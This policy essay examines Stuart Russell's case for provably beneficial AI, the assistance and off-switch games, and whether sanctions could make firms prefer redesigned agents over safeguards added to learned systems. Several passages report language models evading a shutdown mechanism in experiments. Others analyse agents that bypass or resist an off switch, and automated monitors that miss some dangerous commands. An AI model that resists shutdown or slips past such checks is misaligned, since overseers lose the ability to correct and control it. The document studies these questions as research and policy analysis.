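# Regulation as a substitute for the market competitiveness of provably beneficial AI designs

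## What is a provably beneficial design, and how can a law bear on it?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the term "provably beneficial AI" for AI whose design supports a proof, under stated assumptions, that people are better off with it. Companies instead build the leading AI products by training very large neural networks, whose inner workings they cannot fully explain, and adding safeguards afterwards. A law might give those companies a reason to build provably beneficial AI when the market does not, or it might mainly encourage them to add more safeguards.

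### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the prevailing approach to AI the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. For example, a route planner gets a destination and a cost function, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a numerical reward to maximise. Russell objects that this works only when someone can state the objective completely and correctly, which is easy for chess but nearly impossible for most real-world tasks.

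*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. This is a nuisance in a weak robot but worse in a very capable machine, because almost any objective gives the machine a reason to stay switched on. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and this holds even if nobody programs in a survival instinct. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* (2017) start from the premise that machines will eventually make better decisions than people, since they will take in more information and look further ahead. If so, people may not be able to go back and correct a mistake in the objective.

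Today's language models fit this description imperfectly because, as Russell grants in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), they do not optimise a fixed objective. Developers train them to imitate people, who have goals, and Russell expects the models to acquire goals through this imitation and pursue them as their own. This conjecture about what training produces is weaker than the argument about fixed objectives.

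There is some evidence that AI systems can resist being shut down. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over a user's message. The experiment shows that some models resist shutdown but not why, so it supports Russell's worry more than his explanation.

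### The assistance game

Russell proposes instead a machine whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences. The machine does not know these preferences at the start and has to learn them from what people do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model that researchers now mostly call an assistance game.

A person and an assistant act in a shared world. At the start, a draw from a prior distribution P₀ sets the state of the world, s, and a parameter θ, which represents what the person wants. Both know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, each observes the state, chooses an action, and sees the other's action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ the assistant's. The assistant can base its choices only on the history of states and actions it has seen, while the person can also use θ.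 Together they try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

The assistant thus has no payoff of its own. If it learns that the person wants coffee, it rates actions that get her coffee more highly, without wanting coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that, under optimal play, the assistant can ignore everything in the history except the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each thing the person might want. From here on, "preference-uncertain design" means an agent that keeps such an estimate, with its uncertainty, and acts on it.

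Their example with office supplies shows how this differs from watching people and copying their goals. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, and an assistant that began with no idea of θ infers that she likes paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 on her own two items, but the assistant can read this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Because they share the same payoff, both have a reason for her to teach and for the assistant to read her actions as teaching, without anyone programming in either habit.

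### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the model to a single decision about a possible action. The assistant can take the action at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant waits, a person who knows what she wants allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once, even though the assistant rates the action as probably good.

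The general theorem is that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the assistant's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. This is related to the decision-theory result that free information cannot hurt. But the switch has to carry information. If a coin toss decided whether the assistant was switched off, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting.

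Real people are somewhere between the oracle and the coin. If a person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. The same reasoning applies to probabilities other than 0.6. If p is the probability that the action is good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is therefore worth 10(1 − p − e) more than acting, so the assistant defers only if the person errs less often than the assistant expects to be wrong itself.

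| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if the person never errs | Advantage of waiting | Error rate that wipes out the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the standard model. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking a human, and any chance of human error makes it prefer not to ask. This is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. It becomes a problem when the machine is certain of the wrong objective.

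A flat error rate is a harsher assumption than the paper's, which is that people err less when more is at stake. In its model, a person allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 40 per cent of the time when an action is worth 10 would err less than 2 per cent of the time when it is worth 100. Deference would then be most robust when the stakes are highest. But the formula assumes that people are this much more reliable about large decisions than small ones, which may not be true.

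An assistant can also be too uncertain about what the customer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a designer who makes the assistant less sure of the customer's wishes than the evidence warrants. Beyond a certain point, more uncertainty kept raising the assistant's incentive to wait but lowered the value it delivered, and that value fell faster when the assistant had more actions to choose among. A law therefore could not sensibly require assistants to be as uncertain as possible.

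### What "provably" covers

In his talk, Russell describes the task as finding a mathematical problem such that people are sure to be happy with the result, however well the machine solves it, and he proposes the assistance game as a candidate. A proof of benefit is therefore conditional. If the game describes the situation and the machine solves the game, the person is no worse off for having the machine. For this to hold, the machine must have a correct model of how the person's behaviour relates to her preferences, find the best policy or something near it, and have a prior that gives some probability to what she really wants. Critics have worked out what happens when these conditions fail, and the consequences are sometimes serious.

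Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines the effect of a programming error in a game where one action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and another is worth 1, with θ equally likely to be 0 or 1. One assistant in ten has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ, so it prefers the first action whatever θ is. In 5 per cent of all cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Since she can never gain more than 2, she loses on average. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty assistant calculates that continuing is better than stopping, whatever her order reveals about θ. Hard-wiring the assistant to obey the switch raises her average to 0.9, provided it cannot avoid the point where the switch works. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and asks for guarantees that rest on one small verified module.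 A regulator might well agree, since a small module is far easier to inspect than a prior over everything a person could want.

Subtler errors also matter. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines methods that infer what people want from what they do. It finds that most of these methods can guarantee a reward function with the right optimal policies only if they assume exactly the right account of how much people discount the future and of how the world responds to actions. The paper allows that nearly right assumptions will presumably give nearly right policies, but a proof would have to establish this.

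Even when all those conditions are met, the assistant that benefits a person most may not always defer to her. The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Matching code is worth 3 on 1.0 and 5 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 crashes 1.0, which is worth −5, while code for 1.0 fails harmlessly on 2.0, which is worth −1. If the assistant always asks, her best reply is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only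 about the 2.0 code.

The best assistant bypasses the switch half the time, even though it and the person are both rational and share the same goal. Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows whatever it knows, or if it can pass on everything it has observed. Otherwise, telling the person more can make the best assistant defer less. A flat legal ban on bypassing the switch would lower this pair's average payoff by 0.75. That loss may be worth accepting for control, but a legislature that wants obedience will have to require it explicitly, because a proof of benefit does not guarantee it. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* reports work on the missing guarantee, that an agent accepts correction over many steps when neither side sees everything. The claim that these guarantees are the first is the paper's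 own.

It is unclear whether people have anything like θ. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that an assistance game assumes the existence of the utility function it estimates. If liberty, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no single scale of value can be the true one. Benavoli and colleagues accept a milder version of the point. A person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other, and a model that assumes she can rank them will classify her choices as irrational. Their remedy is to let the model represent options as incomparable. Spizzirri thinks this only postpones the difficulty until the machine has to act. He may be right, but human officials also act on values they cannot rank, and we usually still think they can do good. The objection does mean that "beneficial",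 in any such proof, is short for "beneficial by the model's measure". Russell himself says it is still unsolved how to weigh the interests of many people, and whose preferences count when a person's preferences change over time.

### Preference-uncertain, learned, provable

Uncertainty, provability and learning are separate properties of an AI system, though people often speak as if there were only two kinds of AI, one uncertain and provable and the other learned and unprovable. A law aimed at one of these properties may miss the others.

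An agent can be uncertain about a person's preferences without being a trained network. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved assistance games with planning algorithms for problems in which part of the situation is hidden, in this case what the person wants. Its method needed exponentially less computation than earlier ones, but the games it solved were still small.

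An agent can also be both preference-uncertain and learned. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play an assistance game in Minecraft. Their evidence that it helps people is experimental. The assistant relies on a model of human behaviour fitted to data and a search that only approximates the best policy, so theorems about perfect play do not carry over to it. By contrast, chatbots are usually trained on human ratings of their answers, which gives them little incentive to stay uncertain. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that rewarding single, highly rated replies discourages a model from asking what the user meant. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people are imperfectly rational, a machine that makes point predictions of what someone wants, with no explicit measure of its own uncertainty, will not reliably stay under supervision.

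A system can also be provable without any notion of preferences. Engineers routinely verify chip designs before production, and Russell mentions planning programs for logistics and manufacturing whose large plans are provably correct. He also favours what he calls formal oracles, systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. A trained network can make that choice. Because every step available to it is valid, it cannot derive a falsehood from true premises, however opaque it is. A system can therefore combine learning and proof, as long as the proven property holds whatever the learned part does.

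### Retrofit, redesign and the kinds of rule

Russell dislikes the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and must then be made harmless. This approach is called a retrofit here, meaning a safeguard that a developer adds to a learned system after it is built, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter on outputs, or a monitor that watches for trouble. A redesign changes the architecture or the objective so that the unsafe behaviour becomes impossible, or irrational for the agent. The assistance game is a redesign of the objective, and the formal oracle is a redesign of what the system can do.

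A theorem about the assistance game doesn't establish that its model of the person is any good, and only experience with real people can settle that. Russell's claim that a system built to be safe by construction would need no testing, if its makers did their job right, is therefore too strong for the assistance game. Carey's hard-wired switch is in effect a useful retrofit on a preference-uncertain agent. The better case for redesign is that it moves the doubt from a network nobody can read to a list of assumptions that people can examine and dispute.

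A law's effect on the choice of design depends on the kind of rule it sets. A design mandate prescribes how a maker must build the product, as when a building code requires a handrail on a staircase. A performance standard prescribes a result and lets the maker choose the means. Rules on child-resistant medicine caps, for example, require that most small children in a test fail to open the package and most adults succeed, but the manufacturer decides whether the cap squeezes or turns. A management-based rule requires a firm to plan for, test for and report risks, without fixing the result. Food hygiene law, for example, requires a restaurant to identify where contamination could enter and to record its refrigerator temperatures.

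Only a design mandate could require a preference-uncertain agent outright, and to write that mandate, a legislature would need a design to specify in the statute. Russell concedes that researchers must first agree on templates, and in 2024 he said assistance-game systems were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. A management-based rule does not restrict the architecture, so a firm with a learned system and a diligent compliance department can comply as fully as any other firm.

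A behavioural red line, such as a ban on systems that copy themselves without permission, is a performance standard. So is Russell's proposal that developers show in advance that their systems will not cross such lines. Such a standard does not specify a design, so a retrofit that meets it is as lawful as a redesign. It favours redesign only if it requires more confidence that a system will comply than testing and monitoring a learned system can provide, and if someone has a redesigned product that can provide it.

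## Why would the market pass over such designs, and how large is the gap?

The competitiveness gap is the profit a company gives up by selling a safer design instead of the best learned system. For preference-uncertain agents, part of the gap comes from their limited ability. They have so far worked only on small problems, while companies already sell learned agents that write software for hours at a time. Another part comes from customers, who often prefer an agent that keeps working to one that stops to ask questions. A law can change what a company earns from each design, but it cannot by itself make a design more capable.

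### AssistanceZero

For about a decade, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger world in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Their world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Each game uses a house from a collection that people built for an earlier study. The person sees the house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks already in place and what the person does. Both players gain a point when either one places or breaks a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so wrongly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant cannot list them all and eliminate those that no longer fit.

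Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and it built none of the house. They blame noise in the reward, since the score depends on the person's moves as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that touching blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. When they rewarded it only for its own moves and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block, it built 7 per cent of the house. But rewarding only the assistant's moves abandons the shared payoff that makes assistance games attractive for safety. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant may have a reason to keep the person from acting so that it can act instead.

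Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out sequences of moves in simulation before choosing a move. The rules of chess specify what each move does and what counts as winning, but an assistant has to estimate what the person will do next and how much a move is worth, because both depend on her hidden goal.

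AssistanceZero therefore adds two outputs, or heads, to the network. AlphaZero already has one head that proposes moves and one that estimates how well the game will go from a given position. The added heads predict the person's next action and, for every cell of the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house. To evaluate a move, the search draws a likely human action from these predictions and averages the points over the network's predictions of the finished house. Training then adjusts the network to better match the moves the search favoured, the person's actual actions and the actual houses.

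AssistanceZero, working with the same simulated person as in the PPO trials, built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's block moves from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off its search after training, so such an assistant need not be expensive to run.

The quality of the assistants also depended heavily on the model of human behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and built eight models of human play. The models based on the assumption that people act almost optimally predicted real players worst and produced the worst assistants. One of these shared an assumption with the formula in the off-switch game, that people err less when more is at stake. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning, and the researchers used one of these for their main comparison.

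The baseline in that comparison was a network that first learned to predict builders' moves from 10,000 simulated games. The researchers then fine-tuned it to imitate an expert player who had acted as the assistant.

| Assistant | Block moves by the simulated person | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness, as real players rated it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
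| Fine-tuned baseline | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 people. Each built the same house five times, first for practice, then alone and with each of the three assistants in varying order. They needed significantly fewer moves with AssistanceZero than alone. The way it learned from corrections also impressed them. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break others like them.

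These results make it hard to argue that assistance games work only on toy problems, but they are weak evidence about commercial products. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human ratings. Raters would have needed to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, which mean little in isolation. The researchers argue that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. That may be true, but their fine-tuned baseline had only nine games of expert play to imitate, and commercial developers have far more data.

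AssistanceZero also trained in a simulator that had the blueprint and could score every block. No such blueprint exists for tasks like writing a legal brief or planning a family holiday. Laidlaw and colleagues offer no proof of safety, so a company that sold such an assistant could show a regulator only test results, as with any other learned system.

### Theorems about smaller games

Theorists have proved more in 2026, but about much smaller problems. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, studies a person and an assistant who play a short assistance game many times. In each round the person acts first and the assistant responds, and what she wants may change between rounds. They have no common language at first, so they must work out what her actions mean as they play.

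Checking every pair of strategies quickly becomes impractical. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, the person has 10¹⁰ ways to match actions to preferences and the assistant has 10¹⁰ ways to match responses to her actions, which makes 10²⁰ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that avoid this search. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The shortfall from that level shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, halving it takes only four times as many. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe are different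 turn out to be the same.

The conditions matter more to a company than the percentage. The person has to follow a learning algorithm herself, which few customers will do. Her preferences in one round cannot depend on what happened in earlier ones. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, so the method can handle ten preferences but not Minecraft, where a person could want any of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

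In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) take a different approach. They find that a robot can quickly and exactly solve games in which the person can signal any goal without giving up any reward. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, one shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

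Suppose the person wants the shape with two more side blocks, but the robot gives this only a 30 per cent chance. She places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone raises its estimate to 46 per cent, still below half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. No other move of hers would have prevented this. A robot that treats her move as a deliberate signal gets the shape right, provided she is close to perfectly rational. This is progress on deference, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that general assistance games remain intractable to solve while a robot is working. *MindZero* (2026) has a helper infer a person's goal from her actions at every step. It uses a test of similar size, in which the person wants to join two blocks of particular colours.

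### What learned agents already do

Commercial learned agents work on much more complex problems. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and writes software. Anthropic reports that its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

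Adobe uses Claude Code to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three proposed code changes. A vendor's success stories show what companies are paying for, but they are a poor guide to the average customer's experience.

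An assistant that builds a quarter of a Minecraft house cannot compete for this work. If a preference-uncertain agent can't do the job at all, the competitiveness gap is all the profit the learned system would have earned. The gap may be much smaller for narrow tasks where someone can list the possible goals and score the result, as in the Minecraft game.

### What a question costs the user

Even if researchers closed the gap in ability, customers might still reject an agent that defers to them. In the earlier off-switch example, where an action is worth +10 or −10 to the user, asking gains her only 0.5 when the agent is 95 per cent sure that the action is good. If the time and attention she needs to answer are worth 1 to her, she is better off with an agent that acts without asking. She would want it to ask only when it is less than 90 per cent sure.

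An ideal assistance-game agent would ask the user a question only when the answer was worth the interruption, because interrupting her lowers the payoff they share. This weakens the usual commercial objection that such agents would pester people. But today's agents have often asked far more questions than this standard would justify.

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750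 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they seem to prefer watching and stepping in to approving each action.

In August, Anthropic changed the default on several subscription plans to auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. The company's data showed that users had approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company also replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

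Anthropic has an interest in these results, and the testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own code. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't make people act safely, but points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through. Even so, the commercial attraction is clear. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the more productive teams may simply have adopted it sooner.

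People respond differently when a question gives them a real choice. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from their questions. They counted each question as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was unnecessary. They tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Limiting an agent to between one and three questions reduced the attention it used by 36 to 73 per cent and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the task score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from each unit of attention as any other model in the test.

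Customers value a few well-chosen questions, but the best learned systems already ask them, which makes it harder to sell preference-uncertain agents on that basis. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Nobody has proved that it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic warns that it may not. But a customer who already gets helpful questions from a learned system has little reason to pay more for formal guarantees about them.

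Questions can also make users less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers the assistant gave each person contained planted mistakes, which broke requirements in the instructions such as a hotel budget or a delivery deadline. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the advice and accepted more of it unchanged, including the mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision the questions had covered.

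The off-switch calculations treat a person's error rate as unaffected by the agent, but in this experiment, asking questions raised it. A company therefore has a commercial reason to have its assistant ask questions that please users, even if those questions make users worse at catching the assistant's mistakes.

### Harm to outsiders

So far, the user has borne all the consequences. Suppose the bad outcome also causes other people a loss of 100, perhaps because the agent leaks customers' records. With a 5 per cent chance of that outcome, asking gains society 0.05 × 110 = 5.5, or 4.5 after subtracting the cost of the question. The user still gains only 0.5 from a question that costs her 1, so she still chooses the agent that doesn't ask. The market therefore supplies less deference than the people affected would want. In this example, the user stops wanting questions once the agent is 90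 per cent sure, but society benefits from them until the agent is about 99 per cent sure.

This is the standard economic case for regulation, but it assumes that the user catches every bad action. If she caught only 13.6 per cent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, asking her would gain society just 0.75, less than the question costs. The harm to outsiders would have to be about 137, rather than 100, for asking to be worthwhile. An automated check that stopped 89 per cent of bad actions without interrupting anyone would gain society 4.9 if it blocked no good ones, so a regulator who looked only at this example would choose the retrofit.

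The comparison favours the retrofit, because Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous commands. An automated check may do much worse when an action is harmful only because of what a particular user wants, which is where a model of her preferences should help most. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing.

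The example also assumes that what is bad for outsiders is bad for the user, which is often false. If she profits from an action that harms other people, an agent that asks her will get permission and go ahead. A preference-uncertain agent that serves only its owner would not solve this problem, however well it understood her. Either a law would have to hold the agent's maker or user responsible for the harm, or the design would have to count outsiders' preferences too.

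### The firm's choice under a law

Consider a company that could add a safeguard to its learned system or switch to a safer design. Let G be the competitiveness gap and r the cost of the retrofit. Let S be the sanction, meaning everything the company loses if its system breaks the rule and the authorities find out, including fines, damages and lost sales. The chance of incurring the sanction is p_r with the retrofit and p_b with the redesign. A company that cares only about money redesigns if

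G + p_b S < r + p_r S.

Assuming the redesign is less likely to break the rule, this rearranges to S > (G − r)/(p_r − p_b). The extra cost of redesigning must be less than the saving in expected sanctions.

A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the gap is $10 billion, the retrofit costs $1 billion and the sanction is $20 billion. The chance of incurring the sanction is 10 per cent with the retrofit and 2 per cent with the redesign. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.4 = $10.4 billion for the redesign and 1 + 2 = $3 billion for the retrofit. The company chooses the retrofit, even though the redesign is only a fifth as likely to break the rule. The sanction would have to exceed 9/0.08 = $112.5 billion before the redesign became cheaper.

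| Sanction (illustrative, $ billion) | Total cost of retrofit | Total cost of redesign | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 10.4 | Retrofit |
| 112.5 | 12.25 | 12.25 | Neither |
| 200 | 21 | 14 | Redesign |

Smaller sanctions would mainly encourage retrofits. If a system with no safeguard had a 30 per cent chance of incurring the sanction, the retrofit would pay for itself once the sanction exceeded 5. A sanction between 5 and 112.5 would lead the company to add a safeguard to its learned system and do nothing more.

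Better retrofits raise the threshold for redesign. If spending a second billion on safeguards cut the chance of a sanction from 10 to 5 per cent, the threshold would rise from 112.5 to about 267. Weak enforcement also raises it. If the authorities caught half as many violations, both probabilities would halve and the threshold would double to 225. If the retrofit were as reliable as the redesign, no sanction would make the company switch, and there would be little reason to want it to.

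A very large sanction may also drive the company out of the market. At the threshold of 112.5, both options cost the company 12.25. If the learned system earns less than that before these costs, the company would do better to withdraw it. Withdrawal may be the right outcome if the product is dangerous enough, but it doesn't produce a safer product.

Narrowing the gap is much more effective. If the gap fell from 10 to 2, the threshold would drop to 12.5, and the original sanction of 20 would be enough. Research could narrow the gap by making the safer design more capable. A rule that bound every competitor could also narrow it, since customers could no longer switch to an unrestricted rival.

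### Dearer, worse or missing

The size of G doesn't show whether a design costs more, performs worse or hasn't been successfully built yet, and this difference is important.

If the safer design does the same work at a higher cost, a sanction can solve the problem by making the alternative even more expensive. The company then sells the safer product and probably passes some of the extra cost on to its customers. Running costs may not be the main obstacle, since AssistanceZero worked as well without its search, although nobody knows whether this would hold for a general assistant.

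A sanction can make a company sell a safer design that performs worse, but customers may still dislike it. They lose the better product, which is worth it only if the harm prevented is greater than the value lost. Customers may also get around the restriction. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A law requiring agents to ask more questions would have to address users who click through or disable them, as well as companies that would rather not ask.

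A sanction cannot bring a safer design onto the market if the design doesn't exist. The company can only add a retrofit, risk the penalty or withdraw the product. No general-purpose assistant today has a design that supports a proof of benefit, and a large enough sanction can at most make it worth trying to invent one. With a sanction of 200 in the example, a working redesign would save the company 7 compared with the retrofit. A research programme with a one in ten chance of producing that redesign would be worth up to 0.7, or $700 million. With a sanction of 20, the programme would be worth nothing, because the company would choose the retrofit even if the research succeeded.

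## What have Stuart Russell and others asked the law to require?

Russell wants legislatures to ban certain behaviour now and to require a safer design once someone has invented it. He has not asked them to require preference-uncertain agents, because he agrees that nobody can yet build one good enough to serve as a legal standard. His plan depends on how companies respond to the bans before the safer design exists.

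### The Senate testimony

Russell presented this plan to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. His written evidence, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), takes its main principle from the rules on nuclear power, aircraft, medicines and sandwiches, which require providers to show that a product meets specified safety criteria before they sell it. Russell would apply the same rule to AI companies, and writes "so be it" if they cannot meet it.

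Russell admits that nobody knows how to write a criterion that rules out only the systems that threaten human survival. He also admits that AI has no accepted design that a regulator could require, whereas nuclear regulators can require standard reactors. He says in a footnote that assistance games are far from ready for that role. He therefore proposes rules that can work without an accepted design.

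Governments would license AI providers and register their systems, their hardware and possibly their largest training runs. Russell thinks this need not be burdensome. He notes that a new American restaurant needs about ten permits, yet about 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

If a system behaved unacceptably, its provider would have to withdraw it from the market immediately and might also be fined. Russell's examples of such behaviour are a system copying itself, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. He suggests another rule might forbid systems to reveal secrets that were accidentally included in their training data. Four days before the hearing, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments on unacceptable behaviour, but Russell points out that they promised only to give it "significant attention".

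Providers would also need a reliable way to shut down a system and all its copies, and would have to use it under certain conditions, such as when the system copies itself. This resembles Carey's hard-wired off switch. Both a learned system and a preference-uncertain agent could have such a switch, so this rule gives a company no reason to choose one over the other.

Russell also wants a new federal agency that can hire AI experts and write rules without waiting for Congress. He cites the European Union, which had to add a section on large language models to its AI Act because the original drafters had not anticipated them.

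*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, from December 2023, puts more weight on what happens before release. It would require developers to prove that a system will not do certain things, and it adds disclosing classified information to the list. Each copy of an open-source system would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But Russell says that people can easily remove the guardrails from open-source models, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too. His July testimony suggests computer hardware as a remedy. The hardware would run software only if it had a proof of safety or, at first, an authorised producer's digital signature. He concedes that this would be a huge undertaking.

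### Bans first, designs later

Near the end of the July testimony, Russell predicts that researchers will eventually develop provably safe and beneficial AI, which governments "can then" mandate. Until then, he wants the bans to prevent some harm and to push developers to research systems that they can predict and control. The bans are a performance standard, and the later requirement would be a design mandate.

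The first step may not lead to the second. A company facing a ban will look for the cheapest way to comply, which may be a better monitor for its learned system. Better retrofits like this raise the sanction needed to make a redesign worthwhile, as calculated earlier. The bans could therefore reduce harm and still leave governments with no new design to mandate. But Russell doesn't rely on companies alone, and also wants much more public funding for safety research, including work on assistance games, formal oracles and the mathematical verification of software.

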